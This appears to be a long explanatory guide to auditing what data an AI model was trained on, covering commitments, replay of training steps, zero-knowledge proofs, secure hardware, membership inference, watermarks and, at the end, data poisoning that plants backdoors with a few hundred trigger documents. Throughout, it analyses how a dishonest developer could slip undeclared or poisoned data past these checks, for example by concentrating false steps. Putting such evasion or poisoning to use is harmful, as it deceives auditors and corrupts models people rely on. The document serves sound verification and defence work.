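A developer can keep perfect records of one corpus and train a model on another. An auditor might find that the contracts, crawl logs and hashes for five declared sources all match the files in storage, even though the developer also trained the model on a folder of pirated books that appears in no manifest. Comparing the manifest's token count with the training logs could expose the folder, but the developer also produces those logs and could falsify them.

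A curator can check whether papers belong to a vase by comparing it with the photograph in an old sale catalogue. A model's weights look nothing like the text it was trained on, so an auditor needs other evidence that this corpus, run through this program, produced these weights. Researchers have tried to get that evidence by rerunning parts of the training, by proving mathematically that the arithmetic was done correctly, and by using a chip to certify the computation. For all three methods, the developer should lock the contents of the corpus before training starts.

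### Fixing the corpus with one hash

A commitment is a fingerprint of some data, published at a given moment, that binds the developer to that data without revealing it. The simplest kind is a hash of the data combined with a secret random number. The number stops outsiders from testing guesses about the data against the hash. If the developer later reveals the data and the number, anyone can recompute the hash and compare it with the published one. Finding different data with the same hash is practically impossible, so the developer can't substitute other data.

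A single hash of a whole corpus is awkward, because checking one document would require all the others. Xu, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Utility-Aware Data Pricing*, describe the usual solution, a Merkle tree. The developer hashes each document, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats this until one hash, the root, remains. For four documents:

h₁ = H(d₁), h₂ = H(d₂), h₃ = H(d₃), h₄ = H(d₄)

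a = H(h₁, h₂), b = H(h₃, h₄)

root = H(a, b).

Suppose the developer has published the root and wants to show that the third document is in the tree. The developer gives the auditor d₃, h₄ and a. The auditor hashes d₃ to get h₃, combines h₃ with h₄ to get b, and combines a with b. If the result equals the published root, the document was in the tree when the developer published the root. The auditor does not need to see the other three documents.

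Doubling the number of documents adds only one hash to this proof. For a billion documents, the proof needs about 30 hashes, because 2³⁰ is just over a billion. At 32 bytes each, that is 960 bytes. For the 9.7 billion web pages that Ai2's team had after removing duplicates, it would need 34 hashes.

Proving that a document is absent takes more work. If the developer sorts the document hashes before building the tree, it can show two adjacent hashes between which the missing one would fall. The auditor must also confirm that the whole tree is sorted by downloading every document hash, about 310 gigabytes for Ai2's pages. The proof rules out only exact copies of the document.

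None of this connects the tree to the model. Xu and colleagues go further with a training ledger, which lists the documents in each batch, adds a commitment to the updated weights, and chains the entries together as an audit log does. They acknowledge that checking the ledger shows that nobody has altered it, but not that anyone carried out the training it describes. They also build the ledger's tree from document identifiers, so a developer could change a document and keep its identifier unless the identifiers are hashes of the text.

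### Replaying parts of a training run

An auditor could check whether the declared data produced the model by repeating the entire training run, but that would take as much computation as the original. The result still wouldn't match exactly, because small rounding differences add up, even between runs on the same kind of hardware. In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) proposed an approach that needs less computation, called proof-of-training-data.

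Training adjusts a model's weights one batch of text at a time. The developer periodically saves a copy of the weights, called a checkpoint. Under the proposal, the developer gives the auditor its data, code, settings and checkpoints, and the auditor tests whether they are consistent with one another.

A dishonest developer could invent a set that fits. For example, it could claim that the run's "random" starting weights were ones that already lay close to the finished model. It could also choose or reorder documents so that each batch pushed the weights where it wanted. Choi and colleagues guard against both by deriving the random seed from the corpus:

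seed = H(H(d₁), H(d₂), …, H(dₙ), r),

where r is a number the developer picks so that it can run several experiments on the same data. The seed determines both the starting weights and the order in which the model trains on the documents. Changing one comma in one document produces an entirely different order. A developer that trained on one corpus therefore can't swap in a cleaned-up list afterwards, because the new list implies an order that the checkpoints don't fit.

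The method requires the developer to have all the data before training starts. A run in several stages can use a new seed for each stage, but the method does not work for reinforcement learning, where the model's behavior generates the data during training.

The auditor then picks pairs of neighbouring checkpoints, retrains from the earlier one in each pair, and checks whether the result is close enough to the later one for rounding to explain the difference. Retraining takes a lot of compute, so the auditor can check only a few parts of the run.

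For the rest, Choi and colleagues found a cheaper test. A language model briefly overfits to text it has just trained on, meaning that it predicts that text better than similar text it has never seen. They measured this as

memorization = average loss on unseen text − loss on the document,

where loss is a measure of how badly the model predicts a text. In an 18,000-step run of a small GPT-2 model, with a checkpoint every 1,000 steps, the score for each part of the data was highest at the checkpoint immediately after the model trained on it, and then faded. An auditor can sample 1 percent of the documents and check that the peaks come where the declared order puts them.

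The researchers tried to fool the test by joining two different runs and by averaging two sets of weights to fake the checkpoints in between. Both methods left visible gaps in the pattern. A related test could detect when the developer had skipped some of the declared text, even if only 5 percent was missing. These tests used about 1.3 percent of the original training compute, not counting any retraining.

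Additions are harder to catch because the auditor can check for overfitting only on documents they know about. When Choi and colleagues secretly added 5 percent programming code to the data for one part of a training run, the memorization test did not detect it. But the weights had moved unusually far between two checkpoints, and retraining that part confirmed the problem. A smaller addition might not move the weights enough to be noticed, and a developer could hide the movement by leaving out some declared text. The auditor would then have no reason to retrain that part of the run rather than any other.

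Choi and colleagues concluded that their method could not yet detect copyright violations or backdoors, which are hidden behaviors that a particular phrase triggers. In experiments, about 250 documents have been enough to plant a backdoor. If each were 1,000 tokens long, these documents would fill about half of one batch in the 18,000-step run.

### A record of every step

Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, published in September, replace occasional checkpoints with a record of every step. Their software runs alongside the developer's training program and does the following each time:

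1. It takes a fingerprint of the current weights and of the optimizer state, which is the set of running averages that the training program keeps between steps. It also hashes the declared batch of text.
2. The developer's program carries out the step.
3. The software takes fingerprints of the new weights and the new optimizer state.
4. It derives a random-looking number from everything recorded so far, and this number decides whether to replay the step. In the tests, it replayed 1 percent of steps.
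5. For a replay, it restores the earlier weights and optimizer state, runs the declared program on the declared batch, and compares the results with the recorded ones.
6. It signs the record, links it to the previous one with a hash, and replaces the signing key with a new one.

The developer must commit to the result of each step before learning whether that step will be replayed, so it can't cheat only on the steps that nobody will check. Replacing the key prevents it from signing a different version later.

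Copying all the weights at every step would be too slow, so the software records a compressed version. It multiplies each matrix of weights, W, by a fixed, much narrower matrix, Q, and hashes the result:

fingerprint = H(WQ).

Suppose a row of W has 1,000 weights and Q has 10 columns, so multiplying by Q reduces the row to 10 numbers. Liu and Sharma prove that altering 10 or fewer of the row's weights will almost surely change at least one of those numbers. Altering 11 or more in exactly the right combination can leave all 10 numbers unchanged, but replay is more likely to detect an edit spread over more weights.

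The software also measures the size of the training program, because a developer could otherwise hide undeclared text in the program and train on it.

To make the record searchable, the software hashes every run of L tokens in each batch, with L fixed in advance. To check whether the model trained on a passage, someone can hash the passage and look for a match. A match supports an inclusion claim. Finding no match in a sound and complete record supports an exclusion claim, which overfitting tests cannot do. Liu and Sharma's public website stores the hashes in a Bloom filter, a compact index that can report a false match but never misses a real one. Like a Merkle tree, the search cannot detect paraphrases or translations. Developers may dislike the feature because a publisher preparing a lawsuit could search the record as easily as an auditor.

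Liu and Sharma tested the system on models with 100 million to 2 billion parameters. They added undeclared sequences, removed declared ones, and swapped one for the other. With 1 percent of steps replayed, the system almost always caught these changes when they were made in the amounts that earlier research had found effective for poisoning. Training the largest model, with 2.02 billion parameters, took at most 1.19 times as long and used at most 1.11 times the memory. That overhead is small for a small laboratory, but a 19 percent delay would be hard to justify on a run that costs $100 million.

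### What random replay can catch

The detection rate depends heavily on how many steps are false. Let p be the chance that the software replays any given step, and k the number of false steps. Each false step escapes with probability 1 − p. If the choices are independent, all of them escape with probability (1 − p)ᵏ, so

chance of catching at least one = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

| False steps | Replaying 1% of steps | Replaying 5% of steps |
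|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 5% |
| 10 | 10% | 40% |
| 60 | 45% | 95% |
| 300 | 95% | Over 99.9% |

Liu and Sharma spread their undeclared text evenly across the run, which is the easiest case for an auditor. If a developer slipped 250 poisoned documents into 250 different steps, replaying 1 percent of steps would catch it about 92 percent of the time. If it put all 250 documents into one step, the chance would be 1 percent. Concentrating the documents might make the poison less effective, but an auditor shouldn't rely on that.

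The formula also assumes that the developer gets only one attempt. A developer who could secretly abandon every run in which a replay caught it would eventually get a clean record. The verifier therefore registers every run at the start and rejects any that the developer abandons. Liu and Sharma write that, at a 1 percent replay rate, a cheating developer would need 100 full training runs on average to get a clean record. That average is correct only if each run has about 460 false steps, and a developer with one false step would get a clean record on the first attempt 99 percent of the time.

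Because replay is so weak against a single false step, the record can't have gaps. A developer could do its undeclared training in a gap, which would never be replayed, and every recorded step would still pass. With fingerprints of the weights before and after every step, the weights at the end of step 4,000 have to match those at the start of step 4,001, and an extra step between them would break the match. This comparison takes little enough compute to run for every step. Any undeclared training then has to happen inside a recorded step, where it adds to k. Frequent fingerprints also make replays more precise, because rounding differences can build up enough over 1,000 steps to hide one false batch, but build up much less in one step.

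A single falsified training step could still replace the weights with those of a different model. The record contains only hashes of the fingerprints, which don't show how far the weights moved, and the formal proof gives at most a 1 percent chance of catching the swap. An auditor should therefore also ask for ordinary checkpoints and retrain any part of the run where the weights moved unusually far, as Choi and colleagues did.

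### What Training Witnesses assumes

The developer's own machines perform the replays, so the audit must ensure that the checking software reports them accurately. Liu and Sharma assume that the developer can't copy, alter or imitate the attestor, a small, deliberately obscured program that signs the records. Their formal proof relies on stronger, cryptographic protection for the attestor, but their speed tests used the faster, obscured version. They describe some of the protection around that version as "best-effort", and a well-funded developer with full control of its computers would have plenty of time to attack it.

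They also assume that the verifier knows the starting weights. This assumption is reasonable for pretraining, which normally starts from random numbers that anyone can regenerate from a seed. It is a bigger problem for fine-tuning, because the starting model may already have been trained on undeclared text.

The protection is weaker against someone who edits the weights directly. During a replay, the software compares the fingerprint, the whole optimizer state and one randomly chosen weight. Training on undeclared text normally changes the optimizer state, so a replay will expose it. An edit that leaves the optimizer state and the fingerprint unchanged would be caught only if the replay happened to check an altered weight. If the edit altered a tenth of the weights, each replay would have a one in ten chance of catching it. Liu and Sharma tried to build such an edit for a 100-million-parameter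 model, and the fingerprint detected every attempt they report. These results are encouraging, but they come from one team testing its own system.

Nobody has shown that the system works at the scale of the largest models. The main tests used two GPUs, the chips that do most of the arithmetic in training, and measured the overhead over 100 million tokens. Meta trained its 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on 16,384 GPUs and trillions of tokens. Exact replay is harder on such a cluster because the chips can add up their partial results in a different order on each run, which changes the rounding. Researchers also need to test concentrated additions and attacks by outsiders before auditors rely on the system for a frontier model.

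### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets a developer show that a statement is true without revealing anything else. In training, the statement might be that running a declared program on a committed batch and committed weights produces the next committed weights. The developer converts the calculation into a large set of equations and answers random challenges about them, which a developer with a false result would almost certainly fail. The auditor doesn't have to see the text or trust the developer's computers.

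Proving a training step takes far longer than running it. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) report in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* that a data-center GPU needs two to four minutes to prove a single fine-tuning step of a model with 3 to 13 billion parameters, about 1,000 times as long as it needs to run the step. At that rate, proving a 30-day training run on the same hardware would take 82 years. The ratio would probably be higher for pretraining, because these fine-tuning methods change only a small set of added weights. Proofs are slow because they must account for every intermediate value in the calculation and use a kind of arithmetic that AI chips were not designed for.

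*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) reports 17 to 31 seconds per step. Xia and colleagues list the size of the model as unreported, so it is hard to say how much of the difference is a real improvement. The system is unusually relevant to provenance because it ties each proof to a manifest of sources, licences and processing steps, and can enforce a quota for each source. An auditor can check the final proof in under a fifth of a second.

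*A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) points out that these proofs hide the data and the model but usually reveal the training procedure, which companies often treat as a trade secret.

A developer could reduce the burden by proving the link once and reusing the proof. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes ZkAudit, a system in which the developer commits to its dataset and weights and proves that training on the dataset produced the weights. Auditors can then send questions and get answers with proofs. In principle, an auditor could find out how many documents came from one website without seeing any of them.

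Another way to make proving faster is to prove less. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) skips the training and proves only how well the finished model does on text that the auditor chooses. Proving the main operations took 41 to 59 seconds for models of 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters, and 131 seconds for a 13-billion-parameter model. The proving time doesn't depend on how long training lasted. But the proof doesn't show what data produced the model, so it can't replace a training record.

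Liang and colleagues make the developer commit to the weights before the auditor reveals the text. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) shows that this order is essential, because an audit result is weak evidence of a model's general behavior unless the provider committed to the model before seeing the audit data.

*Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, June 2026) argues that proofs could become practical for the largest models if auditors checked only random samples. The developer would publish Merkle roots for the dataset and starting weights before training, then commit to intermediate results at every step. The auditor would install devices to record traffic between the machines, so that the developer couldn't invent a training run. Later, the auditor would pick a step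 and demand proofs for about 4,600 randomly chosen numbers from it. By the same formula as for replays, if 1 percent of the step's numbers were false, the chance of missing all of them would be about 1 in 10²⁰.

The team estimates that this would add 2 to 10 percent to the cost of training a model the size of Llama 3.1, mostly because the machines would have to produce exactly repeatable results. They think a working version is about three years away. Nobody has built the system, and the team lists 13 unsolved problems, so both estimates could easily be too optimistic.

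### Secure hardware

Some chips have a sealed area, called a trusted execution environment, where programs run and the machine's owner cannot read or change them. The chip signs a statement, called an attestation, that identifies the program it ran. Xia and colleagues describe this as fast, but the auditor has to trust the chip's maker and the design of the sealed area, and a flaw in either could undermine every attestation.

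Akgül and colleagues warn that secure hardware alone can't settle a dispute about which data a developer used. An attestation might confirm that the right training program ran without identifying the files it read. A better design would be for the program to compute the corpus's Merkle root as it reads the files and include the root in the signed attestation. Even then, the attestation would cover only the machines that produced it. The developer could continue training the model elsewhere, so the auditor also needs to match the final weights to the attested run.

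Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues object that only a handful of companies make suitable chips, so a government that distrusts those companies or their home countries may not accept the attestations. They expect hardware built specifically for verification to take six to ten years. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, a proposal from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), would rely instead on network taps and on re-running random samples on computers with no outside connection. It keeps zero-knowledge proofs as a backup in case they mature.

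| Approach | Extra cost reported so far | What stays secret | What the auditor has to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkpoints and retraining (Choi and colleagues) | 1.3% of training compute, plus any retraining | Nothing from the auditor | That any undeclared additions are large enough to notice |
| A record of every step (Liu and Sharma) | Up to 19% more time and 11% more memory | The training method and most of the data | The attestor on the developer's machines |
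| Full zero-knowledge proofs | About 1,000 times the computation, for fine-tuning | The data and weights, but usually not the method | The cryptography and the proof software |
| Secure hardware | Low, according to Xia and colleagues | Potentially everything | The chip maker and the attested program |

### Putting the steps in order

No developer of a frontier model can yet completely prove what data it trained on, but less demanding measures are available now. The developer in the worked example could build a Merkle tree for each of its five sources and combine the five roots into one. Before training, it would send the combined root and a hash of the training program to an outside party that records the date. It would derive the random seed from the combined root, and keep the checkpoints and the settings needed to repeat any part of the run. The storage is manageable, since Peigné-Lefebvre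 and colleagues put one copy of a 405-billion-parameter model's weights at about 810 gigabytes, and a hundred copies would take about 81 terabytes.

No one should choose which parts of the training record to replay until the developer has sealed it. The choice should depend on a random number that neither the developer nor the auditor could have predicted or controlled. If the developer picks the parts, or learns which they are before sealing the record, the formula for catching false steps no longer applies.

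If the replays match, the auditor has good evidence that the forum posts made up about 15 percent of the training tokens, as declared, and that no large sixth source contributed. The auditor still can't rule out one extra batch. The broker's claim that the posts date from 2019 remains as doubtful as before, because the proof covers only what happened after the developer committed to the files.

A developer has to do all this before and during training. If it published no root and kept no checkpoints, it can't create a convincing record later, and the auditor can only test the finished model.

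## Testing a model for undeclared data without the records

If a vase has no papers, a museum can have a laboratory estimate when it was fired, but the test can't show which grave it came from. Outsiders are in much the same position when a model's developer kept no usable records or won't share them. A publisher that suspects a developer trained on pirated copies of its books can only give the model text and study how it responds.

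Membership inference means judging from a model's behavior whether it trained on a given item. Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016) showed in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* that it could work on classifiers built with Google's and Amazon's commercial services, including one for hospital records. Language models have proved much harder to test.

### The basic score

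A language model assigns a probability to each token of a text. Let L(d) be the average logarithm of those probabilities for a document d. Training on d usually raises L(d) a little. But a nursery rhyme gets a higher L than a tax ruling whether or not the model trained on either, so testers subtract the result from a reference model that did not train on d:

score(d) = L_target(d) − L_reference(d).

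The test flags d if the score is above a threshold. Members are texts the model was trained on, and non-members are all other texts. The false-positive rate is the share of non-members the test flags, and the miss rate is the share of members it fails to flag. Most papers fix the false-positive rate, often at 1 percent, and report the detection rate, which is the share of members flagged. Many also report the AUC, the chance that a random member scores higher than a random non-member. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and an AUC of 1 is perfect.

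An outsider can compute the score only if the provider reveals token probabilities or publishes the weights.

### Why early results misled

Researchers who tested language models often didn't know what was in the training data, so they guessed which texts were in it (members) and which were not (non-members). WikiMIA, a popular test set, took its members from Wikipedia pages about events before 2017 and its non-members from pages about events in 2023 or later.

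Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, sorted these texts without using a language model. A program that looked only for dates found 52.3 percent of the members at a 5 percent false-positive rate, and one that looked at which words each text contained found 94.7 percent. The best published method that used the model had found 43.2 percent. Das and colleagues beat the published results on all eight test sets they tried. Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks on LLMs are Rushing Nowhere*, found the same kind of flaw in six sets.

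The published methods may therefore have been detecting a text's age or style. A laboratory would make the same mistake if it developed a test for looting by comparing looted Greek vases with legal Roman ones. Even a small gap in dates can matter. Das and colleagues compared scientific papers from February and March 2023, and the March papers were about 25 times as likely to contain "GPT-4" or a formatting term from a conference with a deadline that month.

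Results are much weaker when the texts in the training data closely resemble those outside it. *OLMo-Detect* matched the two groups on wording and, where possible, on date and quality, using Ai2's OLMo 2 models, whose training data is public. The best of 18 methods had an average AUC of 0.68. When the groups no longer matched, AUCs changed by as much as 0.42. *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (Hayes, Shumailov and Cooper, 2025) used a stronger method that requires training many reference models, but its AUC was still below 0.7 in practical settings.

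*Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (2024) suggests two reasons why it is hard to tell whether a text was in a model's training data. Training usually uses each text only once, among an enormous number of others, so the text leaves little trace. Texts in the training data also share many phrases with texts outside it. *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective* (2026) adds that a paraphrased training text may keep its sensitive content but no longer match the original wording. *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks* (Rezaei and Liu, 2022) considers how errors in these tests could affect a court case. The tests often flag texts that closely resemble real training items, so an accused developer can discredit the auditor by demonstrating those errors to the judge.

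### What one reading leaves behind

Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) made the most careful measurement so far in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*. They repeated the last 50 billion tokens of training for OLMo 2's 1-billion-parameter model, in the original order, with a few substitutions. They inserted one document, chosen at random, from each of 7,814 pairs of similar documents. Ai2's own run, without the insertions, served as a nearly ideal reference model that no real outsider would have.

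New documents inserted once scored higher than their partners in 85.4 percent of pairs. But scores varied so much between documents that, at a 1 percent false-positive rate, the test found only 3.8 percent of the inserted documents. A version that allowed for the noise in each document's score found 8.8 percent. Without a reference model, the tests did little better than chance.

The detection rate for scientific papers rose with repetition, from 6 percent for one copy to 41 percent for four and 79 percent for eight, though each figure for repeated papers rests on only about 100 pairs. Ai2 repeated its best web pages up to seven times in a later model, so the text a developer values most may also be the easiest to detect. Traces also fade during training, and documents inserted near the start of the run kept at most 21 percent of their peak effect by the end.

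Groups of documents were far easier to detect. With 13 matched pairs, a test with a 5 percent false-positive rate had an 80 percent chance of detecting the insertions. The test needed 87 pairs for the same chance of detection when the reference was the published checkpoint from before this stage of training, which is closer to what an outsider might have.

Those figures depend on a fair comparison group. Banaei and colleagues compared 13 scientific papers that they had left out of the training data with posts from the question-and-answer network Stack Exchange. The test wrongly identified the papers as training data more than 99.9 percent of the time. The model had trained on other scientific papers, which made it better at predicting papers in general. Testing more papers would not fix this error.

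### Why a high score is not proof

Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained*, argue that the problem goes deeper than weak methods. To accuse a developer of using text x, the accuser needs to know how often the test would flag x if the developer had trained the same model without it:

false-positive rate = Pr(test flags x | training without x).

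Measuring this directly means retraining the model many times on a secret corpus with x removed. Testers use substitutes instead, and Zhang and colleagues find fault with each one. Text published after training differs from x in date. Comparing text from just before and just after the cut-off date reduces that problem, but it works only for recent text, and the developer may have collected that source years before the cut-off.

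An author could instead compare the probability a model assigns to a published text with the probabilities it assigns to unpublished drafts. Zhang and colleagues challenge this test with a thought experiment in which J. K. Rowling picks her hero's name at random and could equally have chosen "Leo Osborne". A model that never trained on the novels would still assign a higher probability to the Harry Potter version, because its training data would include reviews, fan pages and encyclopedia articles about Harry Potter. Comparing the book with its drafts can't separate the effect of training on the book from the effect of training on other web pages that changed because it was published.

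The argument is convincing for an ordinary text and a closed model, but weaker when the developer cooperates or publishes its training recipe. In Banaei and colleagues' experiment, a reference model trained on the same data in a different order did nearly as well as the ideal one, though producing such a model requires another training run. Even where the argument rules out proof, a result from a test with an unknown error rate can still be a good reason to ask for records.

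### Marks that make the comparison fair

Zhang and colleagues' own solution is to create the comparison set before publication. Suppose a newspaper adds a random nine-digit number to each article, hidden so that readers won't copy it. Later it checks how likely the model finds the real number compared with 999 other random numbers. If the model never saw the real number, every rank from 1 to 1,000 is equally likely, so

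chance of ranking in the top k ≤ k / 1,000.

A rank in the top ten therefore gives a false-positive rate of at most 1 percent, whatever else is in the corpus. The newspaper should publish a commitment to its numbers before the test, so that nobody can accuse it of choosing them after seeing the model's answers.

A publisher can also use a secret random key to favor certain words throughout a text. Both methods work only if the owner marked the text before the developer collected it. Text extraction may remove a number hidden in a page's code, and a visible number is easy to filter out.

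Older text sometimes contains suitable marks by accident. *Natural Identifiers for Privacy and Data Audits in Large Language Models* (Rossi, Marek and colleagues, 2026) uses random strings that people post for other reasons, such as file hashes, shortened links and cryptocurrency addresses. The test took 100 of these strings from each suspect dataset, generated 127 fakes in the same format for each string, and checked whether the real ones ranked unusually high. It correctly identified all 31 combinations of model and training dataset, and raised no false alarms on 7 combinations with held-out data.

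Seven is too few to establish a low error rate by counting, so the evidence depends mainly on the strings being random. The fakes must match the format of the real strings exactly, because even a difference in capital letters can cause false alarms. A real string can also appear outside the suspect dataset. The hash of an empty file, for example, is common on the web, so a model could rank it highly without having seen the dataset. An auditor should search for each string and discard any that appear elsewhere.

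### When the model repeats the text

Several plaintiffs have shown courts long passages that a model reproduced. Zhang and colleagues accept this as sound evidence if the passage is long and hard to guess and the prompt doesn't give it away. Continuing "1 2 3 4" with "5 6 7 8" proves nothing, and neither does repeating a password that the prompt contained. If P is the number of prompts tried and U is the number of roughly equally plausible continuations, then

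false-positive rate ≲ P / U.

Suppose the model reproduces 50 tokens of a news article, and each token had only two equally plausible choices. Then U is 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵, and the chance of a coincidence after 1,000 prompts is about one in a trillion. Real choices are not equally likely, so this estimate is only a rough guide. It would be badly wrong for a standard software licence or a famous speech.

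The tester should also turn off any search tool, since the model could otherwise fetch the article during the test. Even then, a match shows only that some copy of the passage was in the training data. If duplicate removal kept a scraper site's copy, the developer may never have trained on the newspaper's own page.

### A framework for documents and collections

*A Statistical Framework for Training Data Auditing of Large Language Models* (Niu, Ge and Huang, 2026) combines many weak scores into three kinds of result: a verdict on each document, a verdict on a whole collection, and a list of suspicious documents.

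The method first splits each document into chunks and computes several scores for each chunk. A formula fitted to documents whose status the auditor already knows combines these into one number. The auditor then compares the chunk with n chunks from known non-members:

p = (1 + number of comparison chunks scoring at least as high) / (n + 1).

A small p means that few unused chunks look as familiar to the model. The document's score is the average of cot(πp) over its chunks, which is zero at p = 0.5 and grows very fast as p approaches zero. A single chunk with a very small p can therefore raise the whole document's score. If one chunk out of eight has p = 0.001 and the rest have p = 0.5, the score is about 40. Averaging 1 − p instead would give 0.56, barely above the 0.5 expected by chance. The auditor then gets a p for the whole document by comparing its score with those of unused documents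 in the same way.

For a collection, Niu and colleagues compare the full spread of scores with the spread among unused documents. If U and U′ are random scores from the suspect collection, and V and V′ are random scores from the unused one, the distance between them is

2E|U − V| − E|U − U′| − E|V − V′|,

where E means the average. It is zero only if the two distributions are the same. The auditor shuffles the documents between the groups many times and counts how often chance alone produces a distance as large.

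To make the list, the auditor sorts the m documents by p, from smallest to largest, and finds the largest r for which the r-th smallest p is no more than rq/m. The first r documents go on the list, and on average no more than a share q of them should be false accusations. The method needs many unused documents for comparison. With 50 suspects, q = 10 percent and only 99 unused documents, the smallest possible p is 0.01, so the list is empty unless at least five documents qualify together.

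Niu and colleagues tried the framework on four datasets and used three of them to test all the steps. The collections had 30 to 100 documents, and q was 10 percent.

| Data and model | Members flagged at a 1% false-positive rate | Collections detected when half the documents were members | Members listed in those collections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific papers in the pretraining of Pythia-6.9B | 15.6% | About 75% to 100% | Under 10% |
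| Synthetic web-style text (Cosmopedia), used ten times to fine-tune Pythia-2.8B | 15.2% | 96.7% to 100% | Under a third |
| Medical questions and answers (HealthCareMagic), used twice to fine-tune Llama-3.2-3B | 53.5% | 100% | About 75% |

In all three studies, the average share of false entries on the lists stayed below 10 percent. For the pretraining data, the framework could usually detect the use of part of a collection but could identify few of the papers. Even when the pretraining data included every paper, the framework listed only 11 to 13 percent of them.

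The fourth study tested only the verdicts on individual books, using BookTection, a set of excerpts from 165 books. BookTection counts 105 books published by 2021 as members and 60 from 2023 as non-members. Das and colleagues had already expected it to have the same date problem as an older book set, so success on it would be weak evidence.

All the guarantees depend on exchangeability, the assumption that the suspect documents the model was not trained on are so similar to the comparison documents that swapping their scores would make no statistical difference. The scientific papers suited this well because the makers of the Pile, the corpus behind Pythia, had set some aside. A publisher testing a closed model has no such set. Niu and colleagues suggest using text published after the model's release, but that risks repeating WikiMIA's mistake.

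They also prove that a departure of size δ from exchangeability raises the error limits by at most δ. That is useful if δ is known to be small, but an outsider usually can't measure it. In another test on the medical records, a comparison group with too many long answers pushed the share of false entries above 10 percent when only a tenth of the records were members. The mathematics is sound, but Zhang and colleagues' objection still stands because the method requires the missing comparison set.

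### Why fine-tuning data is easier

Fine-tuning datasets are small, developers often train on them several times, and the model from before fine-tuning is often public and makes a good reference. In pretraining, each text is a tiny part of a dataset of trillions of tokens, developers often train on it only once, and there is no earlier model to compare with.

In *Data Provenance Auditing of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models with a Text-Preserving Technique* (2026), Li, Eichler and colleagues insert pairs of invisible character sequences into documents. When a tester enters the first sequence of a pair, a model that trained on the documents tends to produce the second. With marks in 40 to 60 of 1,000 documents, the test detected 96.7 percent of the marks, and none of the unused marks tested for comparison caused a false alarm. A trainer who knows about the marks can remove them, which causes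 missed detections but no false accusations. Li and colleagues do not claim that the method works for pretraining.

Trainers can also rewrite the data before training on it. In *Auditing Data Provenance in LLM Fine-tuning via Intrinsic Distributional Fingerprints*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model on real medical conversations, then tested whether an ordinary membership score could tell them from conversations written by ChatGPT, which the model had not been trained on. The score rated the ChatGPT conversations as more likely to be training data, whether or not the real ones had been paraphrased before training. They think this is because the synthetic text was simpler and easier to predict. Their alternative compares the subjects and word choices in a model's output with those of the suspect dataset, and is designed to work even if the data was paraphrased. It needs no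 token probabilities, but it identifies a style of data, so a developer who lawfully obtained similar conversations from the same clinic might also fail the test.

### False alarms among 10,000 documents

Suppose a publisher tests 10,000 articles, 100 of which the developer used. At a 1 percent false-positive rate, the test wrongly flags about 99 of the other 9,900. The table shows the results at different detection rates, the first three of which come from the experiments above.

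| Detection rate | Used articles flagged | Unused articles flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.8% (one reading, nearly ideal reference) | 4 | 99 | 4% |
| 15.6% (scientific papers in pretraining) | 16 | 99 | 14% |
| 53.5% (medical fine-tuning) | 53 | 99 | 35% |
| 100% (perfect detection) | 100 | 99 | 50% |

Even if the test caught every used article, about half of the articles it flagged would be false positives. At the lowest detection rate, the publisher would get about 103 flags. If the developer had used none of the articles, the publisher would still get about 100, and that number could easily vary by ten in either direction by chance, so the publisher couldn't tell the two cases apart by counting flags.

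A stricter threshold reduces false alarms but misses most of the members. At a 0.1 percent false-positive rate, Banaei and colleagues' better score identified 2.9 percent of the members. The publisher would have about 10 false alarms and 3 correct flags. The publisher would do better to choose a group of articles in advance for a reason unrelated to their scores, such as all those on a known pirate site, and test the group as a whole.

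### Using the results in an audit

A positive result for a collection is grounds for suspicion if the comparison group is reasonable. The auditor can then ask the developer for purchase records or crawl logs, or search its storage for the files. The auditor shouldn't name individual articles based on their scores alone.

A planted mark that ranks very high, or a long passage that the model repeats without help, can support a claim that the text was in the training data. If the developer's manifest doesn't list the text under any source, the developer has to explain how the model learned it. The explanation may be innocent, such as a quotation on a website that the manifest does list.

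A negative result gives almost no support to a claim that data was excluded. Suppose an auditor thinks a developer is equally likely to have used a book or not, and the test flags 3.8 percent of used books and 1 percent of unused ones. If the test doesn't flag the book, the probability that the developer used it falls only from 50 percent to about 49 percent. The absence of a mark is also weak evidence if the developer could have filtered the mark out.

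Showing that the declared sources are complete is even harder, because testers can only try texts they already have. If the undeclared source is a private archive that no outsider has seen, testers won't know what to test for.

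## Auditing for poisoned data

Poisoning means placing text in training data on purpose so that the trained model misbehaves. Membership tests need a text to try, and an auditor looking for poison usually doesn't have one. The auditor also doesn't know how many documents or what misbehavior to look for. An auditor with good records can largely determine whether someone could have poisoned the corpus. It is harder to establish that nobody did, because this is an exclusion claim about text that the auditor can't describe in advance.

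### How little text it takes

Earlier researchers usually measured poison as a percentage of the corpus, which was reassuring because even 0.1 percent of a modern corpus is far more text than most attackers could supply. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando et al., 2025) tested whether the percentage is what matters by training 72 models from scratch. The models had 600 million to 13 billion parameters and trained on 6 to 260 billion tokens, with more text for the larger ones. The team mixed in 100, 250 or 500 documents that paired a trigger phrase with gibberish, then checked whether each model produced gibberish after the phrase and wrote normally otherwise.

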